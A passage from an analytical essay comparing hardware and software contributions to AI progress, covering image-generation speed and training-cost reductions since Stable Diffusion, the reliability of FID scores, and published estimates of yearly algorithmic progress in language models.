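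This rule is simple, and GAN researchers might have found it years earlier if so many of them had not moved to diffusion. Researchers on GANs and diffusion also borrowed from each other. Dhariwal and Nichol improved their diffusion model with a component from BigGAN, and Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion partly against a discriminator, a technique from GANs.

The later GANs make it plausible that image generation did not need diffusion in particular. They are poor evidence that it needed no new algorithms, because nobody has shown that a GAN built only with methods available in 2018 gets similar results with more computation.

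### Three different dates

Image generation has at least three arrival dates, and different causes explain them. The case for hardware is most convincing when image generation is treated as arriving in a single event in 2022.

By about 2017, chips were cheap enough to train and run a model like Stable Diffusion. This date is based on hardware alone, and nobody yet knew how to build such a model.

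DALL-E first drew recognisable pictures of unusual requests in January 2021, and GLIDE and DALL-E 2 made convincing ones between December 2021 and April 2022. The delay of about four years after 2017 came mainly from missing methods and data. Hardware had some influence, since it made experiments cheaper and so helped people find the methods sooner.

Stable Diffusion, which people could run at home, came out in August 2022, eight months after GLIDE. Nvidia did not launch a new generation of gaming cards in those months. The full GLIDE model was too large for most home cards, and OpenAI published only a much smaller version. Latent diffusion made a good model small enough to run on these cards, and Stability AI paid to train Stable Diffusion and released it for free.

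The last date depended heavily on what companies chose to release. According to *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, more than 1.5 million people had tried DALL-E 2 before OpenAI opened it to everyone in September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion was released. By July, people were also widely sharing cruder pictures from Craiyon, a free website, on social media. DALL-E 2 and Craiyon users needed only a web browser, so the graphics cards they owned did not affect when they could start generating images.

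Without compression, image generation would still have reached some homes. The RTX 3090 had 24 GB of memory in 2020, enough to hold GLIDE's weights at 16 bits, but it cost $1,499. Most owners of gaming PCs would have had to wait for cheaper cards with more memory, and memory per dollar has hardly improved since 2016. Compression, an algorithmic improvement, probably let them generate images at home years earlier.

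## New cards against new software in image generation since 2022

The dates on which image generators appeared are not enough to fully separate the effects of hardware and software, because both kept improving and each helped the other. A crossed comparison, which Christiano proposed for chess programs, separates them more directly. Running an old program on a new machine shows the gain from hardware alone, and running a new program on an old machine does the same for software. Also testing the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one shows how much of the progress required both.

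### Twenty years of SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) carried out this experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, on programs for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The solver has to find values that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist.

The old machine was a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the new one was a 2019 server. The three old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the three new ones from 2016 to 2019. Each solver tried the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each. The table shows the average number solved.

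| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone raised the number of problems solved by 27, and new software alone raised it by 41. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the margin is narrow, and it disappears if we count every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve. By that count, the group of old solvers on the new machine and the group of new solvers on the old machine both solved 124.

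Together, new hardware and new software added 138 problems, about twice the sum of their separate gains. Hardware adds 27 problems if it improves first and 97 if it improves second. Software adds 41 if it improves first and 111 if it improves second, so its share of the progress could be anything from 30% to 80%.

Part of this effect comes from counting solved problems instead of measuring speed. If many problems take slightly longer than the time limit, even a small speedup lets a solver finish many more of them. But some new solvers also seem to need new machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, gained little from twenty years of faster chips, solving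 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one.

The design probably understates the benefit of hardware, because Fichte and colleagues left out solvers that use many processors at once and chose problems small enough for the old machine.

### The same model on newer cards

Tom's Hardware measured the effect of hardware on image generation speed by testing 45 graphics cards with the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 50 steps per picture. The RTX 4090 made 75 pictures a minute, 46% more than the RTX 4080. The RTX 4080 beat the RTX 3090 Ti, the best card of the previous generation, by 10%. The best card therefore became about 1.6 times as fast in one generation.

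The RTX 2080 Ti, from 2018, makes an estimated 27 pictures a minute, based on the published percentages and the cards' peak speeds. By this estimate, the top card's speed rose 2.8-fold in four years. Its launch price rose from $999 to $1,599, so speed per dollar rose only 1.7-fold.

The test predates the RTX 50 series. The RTX 5090 has 27% more peak speed and 78% more memory bandwidth than the RTX 4090, so it is probably between 27% and 78% faster on this model.

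### Faster software on the same card

Programmers made Stable Diffusion faster on existing cards within weeks of its release. Lambda Labs found that half precision (16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers) cut running time by 52% on an RTX 8000, a professional card of the older Turing generation, and by 40% on Ampere cards. Ampere cards gained less because they already ran ordinary 32-bit programs in the shorter TF32 format, which gave them part of the speedup that Turing cards got only after programmers changed the code.

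Hugging Face then found that turning off autocast, a feature that switches between number formats as the program runs, made 16-bit generation another 25% faster. Using 16-bit numbers visibly changes the pictures, but not always for the worse. In one of Lambda Labs' tests, the 32-bit version gave an astronaut's horse an extra front leg and the 16-bit version did not.

Later improvements mostly reduced the traffic between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits. Lee and Sarokin (2023), in *Speed is all you need*, describe how they did this for phones at Google. The attention layers turn each row of their table of comparison scores into weights that add up to one:

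weight = exp(score − largest score in the row) ÷ sum of all such terms in the row

A simple program writes the full table of weights to memory and reads it back for the next calculation. Google's version stores only the largest score and the sum for each row, and calculates the weights when it needs them. This shrinks the temporary data from tens or hundreds of megabytes to a tiny fraction of that.

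Lee and Sarokin also combined kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. Each kernel normally reads its input from memory and writes its result back. One common function took eight kernels, with ten reads and eight writes, and they replaced these with a single kernel that needs one read and one write. For the 3 × 3 filters that make up most of the decoder, they used Winograd convolution, which needs a quarter of the arithmetic but more memory.

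With these changes, a high-end phone made a 512 × 512 picture in under 12 seconds using the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 model with only 20 steps. At the same rate, 50 steps would take up to 30 seconds, about as long as the earlier estimate for a GTX 1080, a desktop card from 2016.

The program used 2.2 GB of memory, compared with 3.2 GB for the version that used the least in autumn 2022. In principle, it could fit on the 3 GB version of the GTX 580 from 2010, although Google wrote the software for phones.

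### From 50 steps to four

The largest speedup came from taking fewer steps. An ordinary diffusion model produces poor pictures when run for only four steps. At each step it predicts the average of all the clean pictures that could match the noisy one, and an average of many different pictures is blurry. The model needs small steps to correct this gradually.

Distillation reduces the number of steps needed to generate an image by training a second model, the student, to do in one step what the original model, the teacher, does in several. In one version, the student learns to do two of its teacher's steps at once, then becomes the teacher of another student, and so on until only a few steps remain. SDXL-Turbo, which was distilled from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, needs one to four steps.

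*Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two models tie at 0.55 on GenEval, a test in which a program checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. SDXL-Turbo scores higher on counting (0.49 against 0.39) and lower on giving each object the right colour (0.18 against 0.23). GenEval does not measure how varied or attractive the pictures are.

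Martorella, Galashov and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models*, got good pictures in a few steps without a teacher, by training the model to predict one plausible clean picture instead of the average. They used FID, a score for which lower is better, to compare their method with ordinary training on ImageNet:

| Model | FID at 50 steps | FID at 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, small model | 4.97 | 26.53 |
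| New method, small model | 4.56 | 13.13 |
| New method, large model | 2.38 | 4.48 |

The new method halves the small model's four-step score (lower is better) but takes 1.5 times as much training compute. Four steps still give clearly worse scores than 50.

These results and the card tests allow a crossed comparison for image generation. The times are in seconds per picture.

| | RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | RTX 4090 (2022) |
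|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| The same model distilled to 4 steps | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Four years of new cards made image generation 2.8 times as fast, and distillation made it about 12 times as fast. The old card with the new software would generate an image in less than a quarter of the time the new card needs with the old software.

The bottom row is an estimate based on the assumption that time is proportional to the number of steps, so the table cannot show whether distillation helps some cards more than others. The assumption slightly overstates the gain because the decoder still has to run once per picture, but many distilled models make one prediction per step instead of two, which would save more time. Quality is equal within each row but differs between rows, since distillation usually loses some detail or variety.

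Developers have also redesigned the models. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *E-MMDiT*, compared several models on one data-centre chip, AMD's MI300X, using 20 steps per picture. Their own model uses an autoencoder that shrinks each side of the picture 32-fold, compared with 8-fold in Stable Diffusion. It then compresses the result again inside the network.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | E-MMDiT |
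|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the image network | 860 million | 304 million |
| Arithmetic per prediction (trillion FLOP) | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Pictures per second, in batches of 32 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| Time for a single picture (seconds) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| GenEval (higher is better) | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Cutting the arithmetic tenfold let the chip produce five times as many pictures in the same time with large batches, but made it only 1.6 times as fast for a single picture. Counting FLOP therefore exaggerates the benefit for a home user, who usually wants one picture at a time. The parameter count also leaves out E-MMDiT's text encoder, a language model with about a billion parameters that is much larger than Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

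### The falling cost of training

The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* cites Emad Mostaque for the original training cost of $600,000, while Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites him for around $300,000. A rate of $2 instead of $4 for each of the 150,000 A100-hours would explain the difference.

The start-up MosaicML, later part of Databricks, soon trained a similar model for $160,000 and then for under $50,000. *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, by Patel, Yuen and colleagues, describes how they cut the cost of reproducing Stable Diffusion 2 to 21,000 A100-hours, or $42,000 at $2 an hour. This estimate uses measured training speed and excludes evaluation and restarts after hardware failures. An actual run had cost $47,700.

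They used the same 40 GB A100s as Stability AI, so none of the saving in chip-hours came from better hardware. They made training 2.7 times as fast as in their own first version, in several ways:

- They compressed each image and encoded each caption once, before training, instead of every time the model saw them.
- They fixed a bug that wasted memory and used 16-bit numbers in more layers. Each chip could then process 16 images at a time instead of 4, which kept its circuits busier.
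- They divided the work of updating the weights among the chips, so that each chip no longer repeated all of it.
- They calculated a running average of the weights, which improves the final model, only during the last 50,000 of 1.4 million training steps.

The cost fell 14-fold, from $600,000 to $42,000. The lower hourly price accounts for a factor of 2 and the reduction in chip-hours for a factor of 7. Most of the reduction in chip-hours came from higher utilisation, as the chips went from about 5% of their peak speed to about 17%. The reproduction's image network needed about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²¹ for the original by the same method. Including the saving from compressing each image only once, total FLOP fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, which leaves a factor of 3.5 to 6 for utilisation.

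### A model for $1,890

Sehwag and colleagues went much further with MicroDiT, which they trained in 2.6 days on eight H100s. They divided each compressed image into patches and removed 75% of them during most of the training. The cost of training a model of this kind is roughly proportional to the number of patches:

training cost ∝ images × parameters × patches per image

Removing most of an image's patches normally ruins the training, because the model never sees what was in them. Sehwag and colleagues put a small network, the patch-mixer, in front of the large one. It combines information across patches before the program removes any, so the remaining patches still contain some information about the whole image. They compared this with training a smaller model using the same amount of computation. Removing 75% of the patches gave slightly better results than the smaller model, but at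 87.5% the smaller model had the better FID.

Their published timings allow a second crossed comparison, this time for training. The figures are days on a machine with eight chips.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 781 | About 310 |
| MicroDiT (2024) | 6.6 | 2.6 |

The figure of 310 is estimated from Sehwag and colleagues' finding that the H100 trained their model 2.5 times as fast as the A100. New software cut the time 118-fold, and new hardware cut it 2.5-fold. The two models are not quite equal, since MicroDiT has a worse FID (12.7 against 11.2) and a slightly better GenEval score (0.46 against 0.43). The original run was also inefficient. Compared with the 21,000 A100-hours of the MosaicML reproduction, MicroDiT's reduction is about 17-fold.

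The newer chip saved time but no money. The supplement to *Stretching Each Dollar* prices an A100 at $1.50 an hour and an H100 at 2.5 times as much, to match its speed. The fall from $600,000 to $1,890, a factor of 317, therefore breaks down as follows:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP | 15 to 29 |
| Higher utilisation | 4 to 8 |
| Lower price for an hour on an A100 | 2.7 |
| Faster chips | 1, by assumption |

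The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many FLOP the original took. On a logarithmic scale, doing less arithmetic accounts for about half of the fall, better use of the chips for a quarter to a third, and cheaper chip time for about a sixth. Even that sixth is not all hardware progress, because the 2022 price is Amazon's and the later price is from a cheaper supplier.

### Cheap runs in 2025 and 2026

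Later developers have trained better models for similar amounts of money. In the next table, the FLOP figures for the last three models assume 30% utilisation, and the costs of E-MMDiT and *Know, then Draw* assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost | FLOP | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | 150,000 (A100) | $600,000 | 5–10 × 10²¹ | 0.8–1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| MosaicML reproduction (2023) | 21,000 (A100) | $42,000 | 4–5 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
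| MicroDiT (2024) | 500 (H100) | $1,890 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| E-MMDiT (2025) | 290 (MI300X) | $600 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| PRX test run (2026) | 770 (H200) | $1,500 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| *Know, then Draw* (2026) | 6,600 (H100) | $13,000 | 7 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Since 2024, lower prices per FLOP have reduced training costs more than reductions in the number of FLOP have. The PRX run cost slightly less than MicroDiT but used about twice as many FLOP, partly to make larger pictures. An H200 cost $2 an hour, compared with the $3.75 that Sehwag and colleagues assumed for an H100.

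*Know, then Draw* (2026) describes a model that took about as much arithmetic as the first Stable Diffusion but cost roughly one forty-fifth as much, because of higher utilisation, faster chips and a lower hourly price. This is the clearest case of cheaper FLOP in the table, though the size of the saving depends on the assumed utilisation and price.

Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026) describes a run in which the photo-editing company trained a model on 32 H200s in 24 hours. Half of the image patches skipped most of the network's layers, and a separate vision model guided the training. The model's images followed prompts well but had flawed textures and occasional odd anatomy. According to Photoroom's *PRX Pixel*, the run only tested the method, and the company trained its released model separately.

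The PRX model works directly on pixels, without the compression that helped Stable Diffusion run on home graphics cards. It reduces the computation by treating each block of 32 × 32 pixels as one patch, so a 1,024 × 1,024 picture has only 1,024 patches. Photoroom credits both this design and modern hardware. Compressing images first was therefore not the only good way to reduce the computation.

Some new models cost more, and the cheapest are very limited. In 2023, Salesforce's *Prototyping XGen-Image-1* reported a cost of about $75,000 on Google's TPU chips for a model that followed descriptions as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5. *MiniDog* (2026) trains a model in about an hour on four RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, but the model draws only dogs.

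These costs don't include the cost of developing the more expensive models whose output the cheap ones were trained on. Sehwag and colleagues trained MicroDiT partly on pictures from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and Photoroom used only computer-generated pictures. Nobody could have trained models this way before the more expensive ones existed.

The costs of experiments are missing too. For *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran over 300 experiments on how best to train an image model, using more than 700,000 hours on Google's TPU v6e chips. At roughly $2.70 an hour, that would cost about $1.9 million. A Google research programme provided most of the computing power.

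### What the best open models of 2026 need

The best open models, which anyone can download, are much more capable than Stable Diffusion was: they can follow a description of several sentences and put long, legible text in a picture. Zeng and colleagues compared leading models in June 2026 on PRISM, which scores how well a picture matches a detailed description and how good it looks, and on LongText, which scores the text written in the picture. The memory columns give only the size of the image network's weights.

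| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | PRISM | LongText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 73.9 | 0.94 |
| Z-Image | 6 billion | 12 GB | 3 GB | 74.2 | 0.94 |
| i1 | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 70.1 | 0.92 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB | 65.1 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 61.9 | 0.32 |

At 16 bits, Qwen-Image is too large for any gaming card, since even the RTX 5090 has only 32 GB. Z-Image gets nearly the same scores with less than a third of the parameters. Alibaba also released a distilled version of Z-Image that takes eight steps and fits on a 16 GB card.

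The text encoder also needs memory, but a program can remove it from the card once it has processed the description. i1's image network would then fit on an 8 GB GTX 1080 from 2016, although it would run slowly. Better training has therefore made good pictures possible on old cards, as better code did in 2022.

*LLaDA-Image* (September 2026) reports the highest score of any open model on another test, Qwen-Image-Bench. The model's image network has 6 billion parameters, and a separate language model interprets the description. Its developers first trained it on pictures without captions.

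Training the best models is still expensive. Z-Image's developers put the full cost of training at 314,000 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, or about $630,000. Stable Diffusion originally cost almost exactly the same to train. At 30% utilisation, Z-Image's hours amount to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 to 70 times as many as Stable Diffusion's. Frontier developers have thus used cheaper computation to train much larger models instead of spending less.

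Zeng and colleagues' experiments also provide evidence about how much data an image model needs. They trained one model on about 88 million different pictures and another on 4.4 million, which they repeated more often. With the smaller set, the score fell only from 58.7 to 57.7 on PRISM and from 0.384 to 0.382 on LongText. One of their sources was Yahoo's 2014 Flickr collection, which lacked detailed captions, so they used a recent AI model to write them.

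### Why equal quality is hard to establish

Every statement that a model reaches "the same quality" with less computation depends on a measure of quality. The most common one is FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance. Inception, a network that Google trained to classify photographs, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers describing its content. FID then compares these numbers for the generated and the real pictures:

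FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets, and the tables C₁ and C₂ describe how the 2,048 numbers vary together within each set. The trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. FID is zero when both the averages and the variation match. It describes the whole set, so it does not measure the quality of any particular picture.

Chance affects FID scores more than most researchers had assumed. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same model 25 times on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training, and scored each version on ten sets of generated pictures. The scores ranged from 33.6 to 35.7. Retraining the model changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures with the same model. Most papers report one training run, and some add a margin of error that covers only the smaller variation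 between sets of pictures.

The typical variation between training runs was about 1.3% of the score, and neither larger models nor longer training reliably reduced it. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any difference below about 2% as inconclusive.

A small difference in FID can correspond to a large difference in computation, because the score improves slowly towards the end of training. The luckiest run of the largest model reached a given FID with half the computation that the unluckiest needed, and for the two smallest models the luckiest run needed a fifth less. A 1.3-fold training speedup reported from a single run may therefore be due entirely to luck, but a 118-fold reduction is far too large to explain that way. This variation was measured in one family of models on ImageNet and may differ for models that generate images from descriptions.

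Errors that push the score in one direction are a bigger problem for large reductions, and repeating the training doesn't remove them. Sehwag and colleagues trained one version of MicroDiT on real pictures and another on both real and computer-generated ones. The two had nearly identical FIDs (12.72 and 12.66) and the same GenEval score. But when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared pictures the two versions had made from the same descriptions, it chose the second version's in 63% of cases and the first's in 21%. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier findings that diffusion models do worse on FID than in human ratings, and that resizing or saving pictures differently can change the score as much as a supposed breakthrough does.

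Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Sehwag and colleagues list an FID of 17.9 for the first DALL-E, but other comparisons give about 28.

Newer tests also have weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues point out that many developers train their models on a small set of pictures that raises GenEval scores without improving other results. One such model, a version of BLIP3o-NEXT, beats Qwen-Image on GenEval (0.90 to 0.87) but scores only 0.11 on LongText, where Qwen-Image scores 0.94. Zeng and colleagues' own model comes close to Qwen-Image on several tests with less than a sixth of the parameters, but they acknowledge that its pictures look noticeably worse.

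## Estimating software progress from records of past models

Each comparison of image generators covers a few models on one task. To estimate how fast software improves across a whole field, researchers collect records of many past models and look for a trend. They need to know when each model came out, how much compute its training took and how well it performs. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most tests stop being useful after a few years because the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so even the larger studies rely on only one or two hundred models.

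### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One approach is to choose a score that some early model reached and track the least compute that any later model needs to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI for networks that classify photographs:

1. They retrained AlexNet, the network from 2012, and recorded its accuracy. For 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs, the correct category was among its five best guesses.
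2. They trained about 15 later networks, mostly with published code and settings, and noted when each one matched AlexNet.
3. They calculated the compute that each network had used by then, as FLOP per image × images in the training set × passes through the set.
4. They kept the networks that needed less compute than any earlier one, and measured how fast this record fell.

GoogLeNet, from 2014, could be trained to match AlexNet with about a quarter of AlexNet's compute. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, because it did half as much arithmetic per image and took 4 passes through the training photographs instead of 90. The compute required to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

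Small decisions affect this result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often made the newer networks look 2 to 4 times as efficient.

The choice of target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated the halving time for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet. It was 7.7 months for a network that classifies 60% of photographs correctly and about three weeks for one that classifies 88% correctly. An old design can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer designs save little. But it might never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, and the saving from newer designs then looks enormous.

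### A scaling law with a date in it

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to all the models in their records, whatever their scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted this approach to text. (Anson Ho of Epoch AI is not the Ho who developed DDPM.) They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text, and added the publication date:

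L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) |
| E | The error that remains however good the model is, because nobody can fully predict text |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Number of tokens in the training text |
| A, B | Constants that set how much error comes from a small model and from too little text |
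| α, β | How quickly those two errors shrink as N and D grow |
| Y, Y₀ | The model's publication date and a fixed reference year |
| p, q | How quickly the two errors shrink each year when N and D stay the same |

The last two symbols, p and q, measure software progress. If both were zero, a 2023 model would do no better than a 2012 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They set E to zero because the data could not determine it. The fit gave α = 0.068, β = 0.040, p = 0.004 and q = 0.036, and the yearly rate follows in three steps:

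1. Dividing p by α gives 0.06. Each year's better methods have the same effect as 6% more parameters.
2. Dividing q by β gives 0.90, so better methods and data have the same effect as increasing the amount of text at a continuous rate of 90% a year.
3. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two growth rates add up to 0.96. The time for effective compute to double is ln 2 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

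Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The median corresponds to 2.7-fold progress a year, which other researchers usually round to 3. Only the total is reliable, because the intervals for p and q both include zero, and when one estimate is higher the other is lower. The fit therefore cannot show whether developers got more out of each parameter or each word. It also cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text, so it measures software progress as a whole rather than algorithmic progress.

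At this rate, software progress from 2014 to 2023 would be equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, mostly because of higher spending, and accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold saving in compute, and some newer methods may help only large models.

For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They also divided the credit for higher accuracy using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each cause contributes over every order in which the causes could be added. Applied to the SAT solver experiment, this method would credit new hardware with an average of 62 extra problems solved and new software with 76, or 55% of the total.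 In image classification, algorithms got 25% to 70% of the credit, depending on which two networks they compared, and compute got roughly 30% to 55%. In language models, algorithms got 5% to 40%.

All these figures describe models from 2023 or earlier, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that had taken different tests. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and gave every model a capability and every test a difficulty, on the same scale:

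expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is a curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% when capability equals difficulty. Its slope differs for each test. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained four sizes by the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly improvement of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6-fold.

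However, the estimate differs between model generations. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies software progress of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. A lower k means that compute raises capability less, so software must have contributed more to the same rise.

Aaron Scher tracked the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach a given score. Epoch AI lists the median reduction across score levels as 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. One score level gave about 30,000-fold, but from only a few models. Scher's own overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

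Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated software progress at 3-fold a year.

The table converts every estimate to the factor by which the required training compute falls each year.

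| Source | Models covered | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (historical) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (historical) | Image classifiers from 2012 | Fitted formula | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (historical) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
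| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models from 2023 | Fitted formula | 6 | 1–50 across Llama generations |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Fixed score | 10 | 2–400 across score levels |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, overall guess) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | AI agents, 2019–2025 | Fitted formula | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All of the above and other evidence | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

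The intervals are wide, and some are still too narrow. Epoch AI's review gives the 2024 estimate a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold after an update to the data. The review's best guess of 10-fold is higher than the 2024 estimate, but it includes later stages of training that the 2024 estimate leaves out, so the difference does not prove that progress sped up. Several of the estimates also use the same figures for training compute, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent estimates would be.

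### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which took similar amounts of compute to train, illustrate the progress that such rates measure. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, in August 2025.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter and token, that comes to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI gives only a rough figure, equivalent to a little over 200,000 hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation:

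210,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 got 44% and gpt-oss-20b got 85%.

Expressing this improvement as a compute saving requires estimating how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach 85%. GPT-4, which scored 86% in March 2023, was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times as much as gpt-oss-20b. GPT-4 already had better methods than GPT-3, so the saving since GPT-3 was probably more than 67-fold. A 67-fold saving over the 5.2 years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates 2-fold to 5-fold a year by extrapolating from the scores of OpenAI's earlier models. At those rates, GPT-3's methods would have needed between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b.

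Starting from GPT-4 instead gives a higher rate. The same 67-fold saving then took only 2.4 years, which makes it 5.8-fold a year.

Part of the improvement comes from extra computation when the model runs, since gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers. But it still scores about 80% on MMLU when it keeps the reasoning short. The comparison is also unfair to GPT-3 because researchers published MMLU after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, whereas developers in 2025 could choose training data with such exams in mind.

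### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Comparing two models released close together can give an absurd yearly rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched Meta's largest model in December 2024 with a small fraction of the chip time:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million (H100) | 2.8 million (H800) |
| Parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
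| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU | 88.6% | 88.5% |

DeepSeek used one-eleventh of the chip-hours. Better hardware cannot explain the difference, because the H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. If software had improved 11-fold in five months, the yearly rate would be about 300-fold.

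Most of the saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Researchers had built language models this way by 2017, but Meta chose a simpler design to keep training stable. The comparison therefore mostly measures the difference between two companies' methods in 2024, not discoveries made between July and December. DeepSeek's total also excludes its earlier experiments.

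Ho, Denain and colleagues give an even more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Carelessly compounding that fivefold improvement over 12 months would give an annual improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

### Compute and dates rise together

Fitting a formula to many models reduces the influence of such pairs, but it has the same weakness as the fit to chess programs, because compute and software improved together. Whitfill and colleagues note that training compute and time horizons each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, so many ways of dividing the credit between compute and software fit the record equally well.

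The capability scale shows how large the ambiguity is. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, while training compute for leading models grew about 5-fold a year. From the equation for capability:

yearly software factor = e^(0.55 ÷ k) ÷ 5

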